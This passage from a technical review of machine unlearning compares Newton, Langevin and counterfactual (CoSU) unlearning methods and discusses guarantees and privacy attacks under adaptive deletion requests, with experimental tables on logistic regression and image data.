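Noise of n^(−1/2) per parameter does little harm for a similar reason. The whole noise vector has a length of order 1, but a new record's inputs are spread over p random coordinates, so the noise changes its prediction by only about n^(−1/2). If the number of releases T grows linearly with n, multiplying this noise by √T would bring it to order 1 per parameter and ruin the predictions. The second step prevents this by reducing the tolerance to 1/n before the factor √T is applied.

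### What the Newton result assumes

The theorems require Gaussian inputs, with a covariance matrix whose eigenvalues stay within fixed limits after scaling. The loss must be convex and three times differentiable, with derivatives that grow at most polynomially. The penalty must be strongly convex and treat each parameter separately. Ridge-regularized linear and logistic regression satisfy the conditions on the loss and penalty. The theorems also assume that the operator starts from the exact optimum and that the order of deletions is independent of the data and the noise. Shang and colleagues leave non-convex models and deletion requests that depend on released models to future work.

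Unlearning requires fewer of these assumptions than speed does. If the gradient check still fails after the permitted number of Newton steps, the operator continues with gradient descent until the check passes. So on any finite dataset that satisfies the conditions on the loss and penalty, the published model is always close enough to the retrained one for the noise to hide the difference. The assumption of Gaussian inputs is needed only to ensure that this fallback is rare and the added risk is small. The guarantee covers the published models but not the number of steps or the running time, so an outsider who can time the updates might learn more.

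A sharpness theorem shows that the counts of two, two and three can't be lowered in general with these tolerances and noise levels. For each case, Shang and colleagues construct a model that satisfies all the assumptions but where, with probability approaching 1, at least one deletion needs the full number of steps. They also prove that, in these models, versions that stop one step earlier and publish anyway fail the (ε, δ) comparison. The first case is trivial because an operator who takes no steps never follows the retrained model.

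The theorem is a worst-case result for particular settings of the tolerance and noise. In the example that requires three steps, the error after two steps is already of order 1/n, but it exceeds the tolerance of exactly 1/n by a constant factor. The theorem doesn't rule out that two steps would be enough with other settings.

### Tests with logistic regression

In all their experiments, Shang and colleagues use ridge-regularized logistic regression on simulated data, keep no hidden state, and set ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The first experiment compares the computation used by gradient descent and the Newton method, with n = 1,200 records, 300 parameters and 300 deletions. The inputs vary 1,000 times as much in one direction as in the others, so the problem is ill-conditioned and gradient descent must take many small steps. With a whole-sequence guarantee, gradient descent used about 125 times as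 many arithmetic operations as the Newton method when it searched for a good step size, and about 132 times as many with a fixed step size. Over ten runs, 14 of the 3,000 deletions needed the fallback after the third Newton step, and these ratios include the fallback's operations.

The gap is plausible given how gradient descent depends on γ. If M/m is 1,000, offsetting the factor √T for 300 releases takes about 1,400 extra gradient steps per request by the formula above, compared with one extra Newton step. If M/m is 10, it takes only 14 or 15 extra gradient steps. The reported ratios are therefore a poor guide to well-conditioned problems, where gradient descent would do much better.

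In the second experiment, the inputs varied equally in all directions, and n ranged from 600 to 4,800, with n/4 parameters and n/4 deletions. The added risk fell roughly as n^(−1.44) for single-release noise and n^(−0.93) for whole-sequence noise. The theory gives exponents of −1.5 and −1, ignoring logarithmic factors. Retrained models with the same noise did almost as badly as the unlearned ones, so nearly all of the lost accuracy came from the noise rather than the Newton approximation.

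The third experiment tracks the error through an update, again with 1,200 records and 300 deletions. With whole-sequence noise, the model entering the last update was on average 2.8 away from the retrained optimum. The noise formula gives a vector about 2.6 long, so most of this distance came from the noise in the previous release. The first Newton step reduced the distance to 0.12, and by the end of the update it was about 0.00002, far below the tolerance of 0.0008. The final model therefore retained almost none of the noise from the 299 earlier releases.

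## Requests that react to released models

People often ask for deletion because a released model has revealed something about them. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, describe Alice, who tries a new language model and sees no reason to have her data removed. Weeks later, after several updates, the model starts to reproduce her personal information, and she requests deletion. Her request is adaptive, meaning it depends on models already published. Many unlearning proofs assume that requests are not adaptive, and Cianfarani and Cohen note that definitions built on this assumption remain popular.

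As the reservoir sampling example showed, a proof that assumes deletion requests are fixed in advance can fail when people base their requests on random choices made during training. An unlearning algorithm may keep those choices, whereas retraining makes new ones.

### Guarantees against adaptive requests

Gupta and colleagues define unlearning for this situation. A requester sees everything published so far and picks each request by any rule, possibly a random one. In this report's notation, the guarantee has three parameters, ε, δ and ρ. For every starting dataset, every requester and every step i, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the requests u₁, …, uᵢ, every set S of models must satisfy

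Pr[updated models ∈ S | u₁, …, uᵢ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(Dᵢ) ∈ S] + δ.

The condition on the left matters because, if the requests carry information about old random choices, that information changes the probability on the left but not the one on the right, where training starts again. The inequality is one-sided, like that of Ginart and colleagues.

SISA, which trains a separate model on each of several random shards, meets this definition with ε = δ = ρ = 0 if the requests are fixed in advance, because removing a record does not change the random distribution of the others among the shards. Gupta and colleagues show that this guarantee fails completely when requests are adaptive. Their example has three shards and a dataset that contains every record exactly twice. Each model is a lookup table that returns a record's label if the record is in its shard and a blank otherwise, and the prediction is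 the majority vote. With probability 2/3, the two copies of a record are in different shards, so two of the three models return the label and the prediction is correct. If both copies are in the same shard, two models return a blank, so the prediction is blank.

The requester now deletes every record whose predicted label is correct. In each remaining pair, both copies are in the same shard, so accuracy on the remaining data is zero. Retraining would shuffle the records again, and about two thirds of them would be labeled correctly. With 300 pairs at the start, about 100 remain, and the probability that a fresh shuffle puts both copies in the same shard for every pair is 3^(−100), or about 10^(−48). The attack uses only the published labels.

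Gupta and colleagues also attacked convolutional neural networks trained with SISA on the image collections CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and MNIST. The attacker could inspect the models. Networks tend to be overconfident on records they were trained on, so the attacker guessed that each record belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of the correct label. The attacker then deleted all the records guessed to be in half of the shards, and checked whether those shards' models had become less accurate on average than the others. After full retraining, this would happen half the time. The table gives 95% confidence intervals from 300 trials. The last two columns show accuracy on new images after the deletions, for ordinary training and for training with enough noise in the gradients to bring the interval down to 50%.

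| Data | Shards | Shard guessed correctly | Targeted models worse | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 65.5% | 94.7–98.7% | 44.8% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 30.3% | 89.0–95.2% | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 59.7% | 97.6–99.9% | 82.6% | 76.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 24.8% | 81.9–89.9% | 84.9% | 81.0% |
| MNIST | 2 | 54.0% | 92.7–97.6% | 96.2% | 94.9% |
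| MNIST | 6 | 20.1% | 84.9–92.2% | 97.3% | 91.3% |

On MNIST with two shards, the guesses were only slightly better than chance, but thousands of slightly biased deletions made the effect obvious. But the test cannot measure how badly the guarantee fails. Because retraining produces the outcome half the time, even a success rate of 100% would only rule out values of ε below log 2 ≈ 0.69. The added noise reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 6.3 percentage points. It stopped this attack, which doesn't prove that it would stop others.

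### Hiding the random choices

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a guarantee for fixed requests carries over to adaptive ones if the published results hide the algorithm's random choices. Imagine that training draws all the randomness it will ever need at the start, as m independent values r, for example one seed per shard. Suppose that everything published is (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private in r. The privacy here protects the seeds, and the training records may remain exposed. The proof has four steps:

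1. The requester sees only what the operator publishes, so the requests are as private in r as the publications.
2. Private outputs reveal little about their inputs. Except with probability δ′, seeing the requests makes the actual value of r at most e^ε′ times as likely as it was before.
3. Once the requests are known, r determines whether the updated models fall in S. For all but a fraction √δ′ of request sequences, the probability of S is therefore at most e^ε′ times what it would be with a fresh r, plus √δ′.
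4. With a fresh r, the requests might as well have been fixed in advance, so the original guarantee applies.

The parameters grow from (ε, δ, ρ) to (ε + ε′, e^ε′δ + √δ′, ρ + √δ′). Up to constants,

ε′ = ε₀²m + m√(δ₀/ε₀) and δ′ = e^(−ε₀²m) + m√(δ₀/ε₀).

Gupta and colleagues admit that the constants make the result useless in most realistic settings. The form of the bound is also a problem, because a larger ε₀²m lowers δ′ but raises ε′. Even if all the constants were 1, reducing √δ′ to 10⁻⁵ would require ε₀²m ≈ 23 and hence ε′ ≥ 23. Limiting ε′ to 1 would leave √δ′ at 0.61 or more.

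The theorem applies to a version of SISA that draws the shards independently and publishes only noisy majority votes. Each vote uses up some of the privacy budget for the seeds, and when the budget runs out, the operator has to retrain everything. With ε₀ = 0.5, δ₀ = 10⁻¹⁰ and votes that are each 0.01-private, the budget runs out after 13 predictions. How often the operator retrains therefore depends on how much people use the model, even if nobody deletes anything.

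### Why perturbed gradient descent keeps its guarantee

In perturbed gradient descent, the starting point, the data and the requests completely determine the hidden model. The distance bound in Theorem 3.1 holds for every sequence of requests, including those chosen in response to released models. The operator draws the noise for each release after the request has arrived, so the request cannot depend on it. The new release is therefore (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained one, whatever prompted the requests. The guarantee for the whole sequence of releases also holds, with the same factor √T in the noise, because the next gap is at most Δ after any history of releases.

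Gupta and colleagues use this argument to explain why such methods are safe, and they include Guo and colleagues' certified removal among them. But the argument doesn't cover certified removal, because that method draws its noise vector during training and later requests may depend on models that contain the noise. The perfect version of perturbed gradient descent, which starts each update from the last noisy release, is a borderline case. Its proof relies on the old noise vectors not being unusually long, but a requester who sees the releases could ask for a certain deletion only when the vectors are unusually long. The guarantee then holds for most request sequences, not all.

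Adaptive requests can still harm the model. The accuracy guarantee compares each release with the best model for the remaining data, and hostile requests may leave data too poor to train a good model. In image-classification experiments, Cianfarani and Cohen found that deletions chosen by Shapley value, a measure of how much each record contributes to performance, clearly did more damage than random ones.

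### When an exact retrain reveals the deleted record

Chourasia and Shah argue that matching retraining is the wrong goal. They imagine an observer who sees only releases made after the deletion. This observer knows how people react to models, but has seen neither the earlier releases nor the requests. Their argument has four premises:

1. Such an observer should not be able to recover the deleted record.
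2. Earlier releases may reveal the record, and other people's requests may depend on what they reveal.
3. These requests can leave a trace of the record in the remaining data.
4. An exact retrain learns from the remaining data, so it can pass the trace on.

It follows that retraining, and any method that matches it, can reveal a deleted record.

In their simplest example, the operator publishes the sum of the records, which is −1 for {−2, −1, 2} and 1 for {−2, 1, 2}. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number requests deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The new sum is 2 for the first dataset and −2 for the second. An observer who sees only the new sum of 2 can tell that the deleted records included −1 rather than 1.

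Their theorem uses the median of an odd number of distinct records. The first released median is one person's record, and a requester replaces randomly chosen other records with copies of it. Once the requester has replaced one larger and one smaller record, the median stays the same even after that person deletes the original. If that deletion is the 13th request, the next exact median reveals the deleted value with probability at least 99.9%. Releasing the exact median after each request nevertheless meets a two-sided version of Gupta and colleagues' definition with zero error.

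People can leave such traces without meaning to. If a model exposes one member of a group, many others in the group may ask for deletion. A later model then represents the group poorly, which is a hint that the exposed person belonged to it.

Chourasia and Shah's other objection concerns stored computations and applies even to fixed requests. In their example, an operator publishes a count of the current records with some property, plus a small error and Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. The error is the number of deleted records with the property divided by the number of requests so far. It lies between 0 and 1, so every release is (ε, 0)-indistinguishable from retraining. But from its deletion onward, a record with the property shifts each release j by 1/j. These shifts add up to infinity, and Chourasia and Shah conclude that an observer will eventually identify the record.

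Their proof doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that some sequences of releases are arbitrarily more likely with the record than without it, but those sequences are extremely rare. The evidence in a typical release shrinks as the square of the shift, and the squares have a finite sum. For a record deleted at the hundredth request with ε = 1, even a test that uses all later releases can't have a true-positive rate more than about 5 percentage points above its false-positive rate. The theorem is still correct, because a small change repairs the example. If the operator adds 1 whenever the number of deleted records with the property is odd, the shift never shrinks, and averaging enough releases reveals the record.

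### A definition that doesn't refer to retraining

Chourasia and Shah's alternative bans hidden states and drops retraining as the reference. They measure closeness by the Rényi divergence of order λ > 1. For random models X and Y with densities p_X and p_Y, this is

R_λ(X‖Y) = (1/(λ−1)) · log E[(p_X(Y)/p_Y(Y))^λ].

For every requester and every step, the definition requires the released model to have a divergence of at most ε from some random model that never depended on the deleted record. An operator who always publishes the same untrained model satisfies this definition, even though that model is nothing like a retrained one. The definition limits an observer's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) to √(2ε).

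Suppose that an algorithm meets this definition with ε_d for fixed requests, and is also differentially private for the records still present, with Rényi divergence at most ε_p. Chourasia and Shah prove that it then meets the definition with

ε_d + p·ε_p

against requesters who have read p releases. They also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary, since otherwise a requester could read a record from one release and write it into the data behind another. The sum grows quickly. To keep the advantage below 0.2 against someone who has read ten releases, ε_p has to be below 0.002.

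Their algorithm resembles perturbed gradient descent but adds noise at every step:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇F(θ_old) + √(2η) · Z,

where F includes a ridge penalty of strength m and Z is Gaussian with variance 4λL²/(mε_p n²) per coordinate. Each update starts from the last published model. For convex, M-smooth losses, with κ = (M + m)/m, they prove an excess risk of order

λd/(ε_p n²),

the lowest order that any differentially private method can guarantee for such problems. The deletion guarantee requires 4κ·log(ε_p/ε_d) steps. If ε_d = ε_p, this is zero, because the old model is already private enough. Accuracy requires more, namely 4κ·log(5κ) steps for a small request.

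The settings M = 1, m = 0.1, n = 10,000, d = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ correspond to λ ≈ 24 and ε_p = 0.5. Training takes 377 steps and an update takes 177. With a million records, training takes 782 steps and an update still takes 177. These updates are longer than those of Neel and colleagues, but they also protect the remaining records. Protection against adaptive requests is weak at this setting, because reading a single release raises the proven limit on the advantage to about 1. Reducing ε_p to 0.002 would fix this for ten releases but multiply the excess risk by 250.

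Chourasia and Shah also prove a result for non-convex losses, with an error that falls roughly as 1/n. The result requires the loss to stay between −σ²log(B)/4 and σ²log(B)/4, where σ² is the noise variance and B is a constant that affects the number of steps. If B stays fixed as the dataset grows, σ² falls as 1/n², and so does the permitted range of the loss. Setting all parameters to zero would then meet the error bound. For a loss with a fixed range, B has to grow almost as fast as n² and the number of training steps almost as fast as dn⁴, so the theorem is of little use for neural networks.

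### The case for the retraining standard

Defenders of retraining can reject the first premise. In the median example, the operator removed the record correctly, and somebody else put copies of it back. Chourasia and Shah themselves say that the requester re-encodes the record in the database. Once a release has revealed the record, anyone could also publish it on a website, and no unlearning algorithm could prevent that. On this view, the operator's duty is to forget what the deleted person contributed, and that duty does not cover what others did with earlier releases.

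*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) formalizes this as deletion-as-control, which compares the operator's internal state with what it would be if the person had never contributed data but everyone else had behaved exactly as they did. Copies made by others exist in both cases, so they don't count against the operator. Exact retraining meets this definition as long as the operator stores only the data.

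Cohen and colleagues add that Chourasia and Shah's definition forbids useful services, such as a public bulletin board where users can post and remove messages. Suppose someone deletes Alice's message, then deletes Bob's if Alice mentioned Bob and Charlie's if she didn't. The remaining messages depend on what Alice wrote, so the board fails the definition even though it removed every message on request. The definition also misses some leaks because it applies to each release separately. An operator could publish a random string of bits and, after a deletion, the same string with the deleted record's bits added to it. Each string alone is random, but anyone who has both can work out the record. Chourasia and Shah deliberately exclude such comparisons, arguing that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request.

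The defence is convincing about what an operator owes the person who leaves. It is less convincing for the exposed group member, because nobody copied anything on purpose and the operator could have prevented the damage with a more private first release. It also doesn't excuse stored computations that keep leaking a record, since the operator controls those.

### What deletions reveal about everyone else

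Cohen and colleagues consider the people whose records are not deleted. Suppose an operator publishes the median of the records 1, 5 and 9, which is 5, and uses the lower of the middle two when the number of records is even. When the owner of the 9 leaves, the median changes to 1, which exposes the record of someone who made no request. This exposure could be due to the choice of the median, which always reveals somebody's record. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a task that an operator can perform privately once, but not while processing deletions.

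In their task, the dataset contains a secret set of numbers between 1 and n, along with a number of stars. A fixed list of n counting questions about the secret set is divided into batches, and the number of stars determines which batch the operator has to answer approximately. A differentially private algorithm can do this once, because a single batch is short enough to answer with moderate noise. The star count can be noisy too, because the task allows a miscount of up to k stars.

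The attacker owns the stars and deletes 3k of them at a time, which forces the operator to answer the next batch of questions. After the last batch, the attacker has approximate answers to all n questions and can use a known method to reconstruct almost the whole secret set. With n = 1,000,000, batches of 10,000 questions and k = 10, the attacker needs 3,000 stars. The theorem concerns very large n, so these numbers only illustrate the proportions. As n grows, the required number of stars can grow arbitrarily slowly, provided that the privacy parameters of the single release shrink equally slowly. The attack works against every sufficiently accurate algorithm, including exact retraining.

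This task is artificial, but Cohen and colleagues also simulated an attack on k-means clustering with two clusters on a line. The attacker deletes some of their own points and watches the exact cluster centres. Occasionally a deletion causes exactly one other point to switch clusters, and the attacker can calculate that point's value from the change in the centre. If a cluster of three points has its centre at 2, and the centre moves to 0.5 when one point leaves, that point was 3·2 − 2·0.5 = 5. The simulated attacker identified several points this way.

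Their proposed definition protects only people whose records are not deleted. An algorithm is undeleted-safe if a simulator that receives the first release and the values of the deleted records can imitate all later releases. An attacker who has the first release and the deleted values therefore learns nothing more from the later releases. Stronger versions cover adaptive attackers with background knowledge, and another version permits a specified amount of extra leakage. The exact sum meets the definition because the simulator can subtract the deleted values. The bulletin board also meets it, but the exact median does not.

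The definition permits whatever the first release reveals and doesn't protect people whose records are deleted. An operator can meet it by publishing a sum once with differentially private noise, then subtracting each deleted value from the previous release. The error then stays the same for any number of deletions. Keeping the deleted records private too requires an error that grows at least as fast as log k, where k is the number of deletions.

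### What release noise can and cannot do

Adding fresh noise to each release fully solves the problem that Gupta and colleagues found, and the amount in Theorem 3.1 is enough. That noise only has to hide the small gap between the updated and the retrained model. It doesn't hide the remaining records, so it offers no general protection against Chourasia and Shah's re-encoded records or Cohen and colleagues' reconstruction. It also doesn't solve the problem of stored computations, since the counter leaks even though it adds fresh noise to every release. Perturbed gradient descent avoids that problem because each update shrinks the influence of earlier data on the hidden model.

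To hide the remaining records as well, the operator needs the larger noise of differential privacy. In the earlier example with n = 10,000, d = 100 and 20 steps per update, σ has to rise from 0.00072 to 0.0049 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This raises the bound on the average excess risk from 0.000026 to 0.0012, and more gradient steps can't reduce it. Neel and colleagues say that the models published before and after a deletion are together (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private, which would prevent an observer from learning much by comparing them. This too is true only with the larger noise.

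If each of T releases uses independent noise, protecting the remaining records requires multiplying σ by a further √T, so the excess risk grows in proportion to T. After 100 releases the bound is 0.12, and the algorithm no longer meets strong unlearning's requirement that the error be independent of the number of requests. For models that depend on the data only through a few sums, such as least-squares regression, publishing noisy sums once and then subtracting deleted records avoids this growth. But the noise is then drawn before the requests are made, so adaptive requests can depend on it, just as they can depend on SISA's shards.

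## Other noisy gradient methods and how they compare

*Descent-to-Delete* contains no experiments. Most measurements of perturbed gradient descent on convex models come from researchers proposing alternatives to it. They tested it on logistic regression, and some details of their set-ups favour the newer methods.

### Noise at every step

Perturbed gradient descent adds noise once, just before release, whereas *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds it at every gradient step, during both training and updates. It uses the same iteration as Chourasia and Shah, with noise of standard deviation √(2η) · σ per coordinate at each step, but compares the result with retraining. After enough steps, the model's distribution settles to one that depends on the data but not on the starting point. To delete a record, the operator continues the iteration on the remaining data, which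 moves this distribution towards the one retraining would reach. The operator keeps only the noisy model, so there is no hidden state.

The guarantee uses the Rényi divergence of order λ. If the loss is m-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz, training on two datasets that differ in one record gives a divergence of at most

ρ₀(λ) = 4λL²/(mσ²n²).

With the usual choice of constants, K further steps on the new data multiply this limit by exp(−ηmK/λ). A divergence of ρ implies (ε, δ)-indistinguishability with ε = ρ + log(1/δ)/(λ − 1), and the operator picks the λ that minimizes ε. Unlike the excess risk, the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

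Later requests are harder to analyse, because each update starts from a model that is only close to a retrained one. The proof has to add the remaining divergence from the last request to the divergence that the new deletion causes. Rényi divergences don't obey the ordinary triangle inequality, and the weaker version that they do obey doubles the order:

ρᵢ₊₁(λ) ≤ exp(−ηmK/λ) · (λ − ½)/(λ − 1) · [ρ₀(2λ) + ρᵢ(2λ)].

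The bound for the tenth request therefore depends on the bound for the first at order 512λ. At such high orders, the factor exp(−ηmK/λ) is close to 1, so gradient steps reduce the bound very slowly.

### One deletion and 100 deletions

Chien and colleagues compared their method with perturbed gradient descent on MNIST (telling threes from eights) and on CIFAR-10, with image features from a pretrained network. In the first test, the operator deleted one record. Langevin unlearning took one step, while perturbed gradient descent took one, two or five steps and could keep a hidden state. When both methods took one step, Langevin unlearning was much more accurate for ε between 0.1 and 5, and about as accurate as retraining.

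That single step reduces the divergence bound by only about 0.1% on MNIST with ε = 0.5, where the best order is λ ≈ 39 and ηm is about 0.046. The noise from training had already made the model differentially private at nearly the same ε, so the operator could have left the model unchanged after the deletion. The test therefore compares private training with a very short run of perturbed gradient descent, whose release noise on MNIST had a standard deviation of 3.73 after one step and 0.57 after five. The accumulated noise in the Langevin model has a standard deviation of at most about 0.18 per coordinate. By the formula in Theorem 3.1, perturbed gradient descent needs about 15 steps to bring its noise down to that level, and its first model, before any deletion, needs no noise to meet the unlearning guarantee.

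The second test covered 100 deletions at ε = 1, and this time perturbed gradient descent had to run without a hidden state. It deleted one record at a time, while Langevin unlearning deleted 5, 10 or 20 together. All versions had similar accuracy, about 90% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. With batches of 20, Langevin unlearning took 40% fewer steps in total than perturbed gradient descent, but with batches of 5 it could take more.

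Most of this advantage comes from batching. The formula in Theorem 3.2 gives about 120 steps per deletion for perturbed gradient descent on MNIST, or about 12,000 for all 100 deletions. Under Heinzler and colleagues' rule for deleting several records at once, a batch of 20 takes about 33 more steps than a single deletion. Five such batches would take fewer than 800 steps, a reduction of far more than 40%.

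The retraining baseline is also too slow. Chien and colleagues started training from parameters with a mean of 1,000, to imitate a start far from the optimum, and ran 10,000 steps. They report that deleting 100 records at once took up to about 2,500 steps, which they count as a large saving. But even from that distant start, gradient descent without noise comes within 0.01 of the optimum on MNIST after about 320 steps, so an operator would do better to retrain than to run a 2,500-step update.

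### A tighter bound for the same iteration

*Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a companion paper by the same four researchers, removes the growth in order. It studies the same iteration but, between requests, tracks distance instead of divergence. Suppose two runs use the same random noise, one on the original data and one on data with a single record replaced. At each step, the distance between them shrinks by a factor c = 1 − ηm, and the changed record adds at most 2ηL/n. The distance therefore never exceeds 2L/(mn), the sum of the resulting geometric series.

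Distances obey the ordinary triangle inequality, so the limit at the next request is

zᵢ₊₁ = c^K zᵢ + 2L/(mn).

For a fixed number of steps K, this distance stays below 2L/(mn(1 − c^K)) after any number of updates. The proof converts the distance to a Rényi divergence only at the end, using the noise from the current update. The recursion is almost the same as in the proof for perturbed gradient descent, and it gives strong unlearning without a hidden state when the loss is strongly convex.

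The perfect version of perturbed gradient descent needed extra steps to remove noise left from earlier releases. In this method, retraining is noisy too, so the proof can give the updated and retrained models the same noise, which cancels. The same argument works for batches of records. Mu and Klabjan's bound has a term that more steps couldn't reduce. That term disappears here because both models go through the same batches in the same order.

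In a test with 100 single deletions at ε = 1, the companion paper's method took about 10% as many passes through the data as perturbed gradient descent without a hidden state, at similar accuracy. With batches of 128 records, it took about 2% as many. But for a single deletion, the original Langevin bound was tighter than the new bound with full gradients. The computation needed for Langevin unlearning thus grows over many requests because of its first proof, not because of the algorithm.

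### Leaving out only the current group

Suppose Alice deletes all her records and Bob later deletes all of his. After Bob's request, the usual reference is a model retrained without either person's data. Benarroch and colleagues instead use a counterfactual reference, the model that would have resulted if Bob alone had never taken part. To produce it, they train on everyone else's data, including Alice's, delete Alice's records just as the operator did, and then run an empty update in place of the one for Bob's request.

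Let Gᵢ be the group of records deleted by request i. The reference for request i is a run of the same algorithm in which Gᵢ is missing from the start and G₁, …, Gᵢ₋₁ are each present until their own deletion. Certification requires the released model θ̃ᵢ to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the result of that run.

Counterfactual Sequential Unlearning (CoSU) handles each request by taking K noisy gradient steps from the last released model. Training itself usually has no noise. When a request arrives, the operator sets the noise according to the group size g and the ε required for that request.

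The actual run and the reference run differ only through the records in Gᵢ, and only until request i. Before that, each step adds at most ηgL/n to the difference, and the same geometric series keeps it below gL/(mn), however many steps and requests came before. (Here n is the original number of records, and the penalty keeps its total strength after deletions.) The K steps after the request use the same data in both runs and shrink the difference to at most

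b = c^K · gL/(mn).

The earlier groups don't appear in b because both runs contain them and delete them at the same times.

Benarroch and colleagues use a single number μ to convert b into noise. At level μ, telling the two models apart is at least as hard as telling apart two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart. In their main experiment, ε = 0.5 corresponds to μ = 0.133. If all requests have the same size and level, a total noise of b/μ per coordinate is enough. Some of this noise remains from earlier updates, so the operator only has to add the rest. In Corollary 1, the limit on the new noise in each update depends on the current request, not on its place in the sequence.

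Theorem 2 combines this noise with the kind of geometric series that bounded the error of perturbed gradient descent. With d parameters and M-smooth losses, the expected excess risk after request i is at most

c^(Ki) E₀ + (ML²/(2m²n²)) · (c^(2K)/(1 − c^K)) · (g²/(1 − c^K) + dg²/μ²),

where E₀ is a bound on the error after training. The first term vanishes over time and the rest doesn't depend on i, so the bound levels off at a plateau. Taking more steps per request lowers the plateau exponentially.

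### Accuracy on handwritten digits

The main experiment uses FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that identifies the writer of each one. The training set has 279,306 images by 2,480 writers, none of whom contributed more than 134. A fixed pretrained network turns each image into 128 features, and logistic regression with 1,280 parameters uses them to classify the image as one of ten digits. Each of 100 requests deletes all images by one randomly chosen writer, at ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/n.

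The table gives accuracy on digits by other writers. The retraining figure is for the model after the last request. The last two rows show differentially private models that the operator trains once and never updates.

| Method | Steps per request | Before any request | Average | Worst release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 200 | 88.4% | 88.3% | – |
| CoSU | 5 | 88.4% | 81.0% | 77.4% |
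| CoSU | 15 | 88.4% | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| CoSU | 31 | 88.4% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| CoSU | 51 | 88.4% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| Private training, all records | 0 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Private training, at most 34 records per writer | 0 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |

CoSU loses roughly one percentage point of accuracy when it uses about a quarter as many steps as retraining. With 5 steps, it loses more than seven points and is only slightly better than the best private model. Reusing old noise helps more when updates are shorter. Without it, average accuracy falls from 81.0% to 62.1% with 5 steps and from 83.6% to 78.2% with 15.

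CoSU's advantage over private training grows as the guarantee gets stricter. With 51 steps, the two are almost level at ε = 1, at 88.1% and 87.5%, but CoSU is 7.8 points ahead at ε = 0.5 and 14.4 points ahead at ε = 0.25. CoSU also performs better when group sizes vary widely, because private training must be set up for the largest possible group from the start. When up to three writers left together, taking as many as 390 images, CoSU with 51 steps averaged 86.0% to 87.2%, while the best private model fell to between 73.9% and 78.0%. The largest groups temporarily lowered CoSU's accuracy to about 75% with 51 steps and 50% with 15.

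The accuracy after 100 requests is good evidence that errors don't build up. Theorem 2 proves that the error stops growing, but its bound is too loose here to explain why the model is so accurate. For a writer with the average 113 images and 51 steps per update, the bound on excess risk levels off at about 12.6 per record, while the measured excess risk was between 0.08 and 0.20. Even a model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. The bound is so loose mainly because it treats the loss as equally steep in all 1,280 directions, when most of them are nearly flat.

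### Five steps against 340

In a separate test, Benarroch and colleagues compared CoSU with perturbed gradient descent and Langevin unlearning on 50 deletions of a single image each. All three kept an accuracy of about 88.5% on the requests they processed. CoSU took 5 steps per request and perturbed gradient descent took 339 to 344. Langevin unlearning took one step for each of the first two requests, but the number then grew by about 474 per request, reaching 24,681 at the fiftieth.

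The Langevin figures come from the original recursion, in which the orders double. A larger σ delays the growth without slowing it. With ten times as much noise, an update first takes longer than retraining at the tenth request instead of the third. Benarroch and colleagues did not test the companion paper's tighter bound, under which a fixed number of steps is enough.

Two choices described in the appendices affect the comparison with perturbed gradient descent. First, the test counts retraining as 610 steps, because the proof for perturbed gradient descent requires at least 515 training steps in this setting. By that count, handling all 50 requests took CoSU the equivalent of 0.4 retraining runs and perturbed gradient descent 28.1. In the main experiment, 200 steps were enough to retrain to full accuracy. If retraining is counted as 200 steps, CoSU's total is 1.25 retraining runs, and each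 update by perturbed gradient descent takes 1.7 times as long as retraining.

Second, perturbed gradient descent had to run without a hidden state. This is fair, since CoSU doesn't keep one either, but it means using the slow version of perturbed gradient descent. Theorem 3.2 then requires at least 261 steps plus the double-logarithmic term, even if the operator would accept more noise. The resulting noise level is 0.0000031 per coordinate, about 1,100 times lower than CoSU's 0.0034, although CoSU's higher level does no visible harm to accuracy.

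The next table shows how many steps each method needs to lower its noise to CoSU's level. The second row uses Benarroch and colleagues' extension for certifying several requests together, and the third uses the formula in Theorem 3.1.

| Method | Records missing from the reference | Hidden state | Steps per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSU | The latest one | No | 5 |
| CoSU, all requests certified together | All deleted ones | No | 38 |
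| Perturbed gradient descent | All deleted ones | Yes | 66 |

The change of reference therefore accounts for a factor of about 8 in the 68-fold gap. The rest comes from how the older proof handles old noise and from its loose constants. With retraining as the reference, Theorem 3.1 already avoids growth in noise and computation with the number of requests, r, by using a hidden state, and the companion paper avoids it without one. Benarroch and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that, with this reference, noise or computation must "necessarily grow with r".

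The result for single images also doesn't hold for whole writers. In a test with 12 writers, perturbed gradient descent took 339 to 349 steps and kept 88.5% accuracy, while CoSU reached 80.3% with 5 steps and 87.2% with 51. The problem is fairly well-conditioned, with M/m = 51. On much worse-conditioned problems, the Newton steps of Shang and colleagues took far less computation than gradient steps.

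### Separate certificates for related requests

Under the counterfactual reference, each deleted group gets its own certificate, which later updates don't invalidate. From request i on, the actual run and its reference apply the same random updates to the same data, and this can't make them easier to tell apart. But separate certificates for 50 groups don't imply a certificate at the same level for all 50 together.

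This matters when requests are related. Benarroch and colleagues tested the effect of splitting one person's records over several deletion requests and certifying each request separately. They built a worst-case user with 16 copies of one wrongly labelled image in a training set of 200 writers. They ran the whole procedure 1,024 times with this user, whose records the operator then deleted, and 1,024 times without. An attacker who knew everything else tried to tell from the final model whether the user had taken part. Each request had a certificate at μ = 0.296, which corresponds to ε = 1, and every update took 5 steps.

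| Requests for the same 16 records | Measured μ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.24 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.28–0.46 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.47–0.65 |
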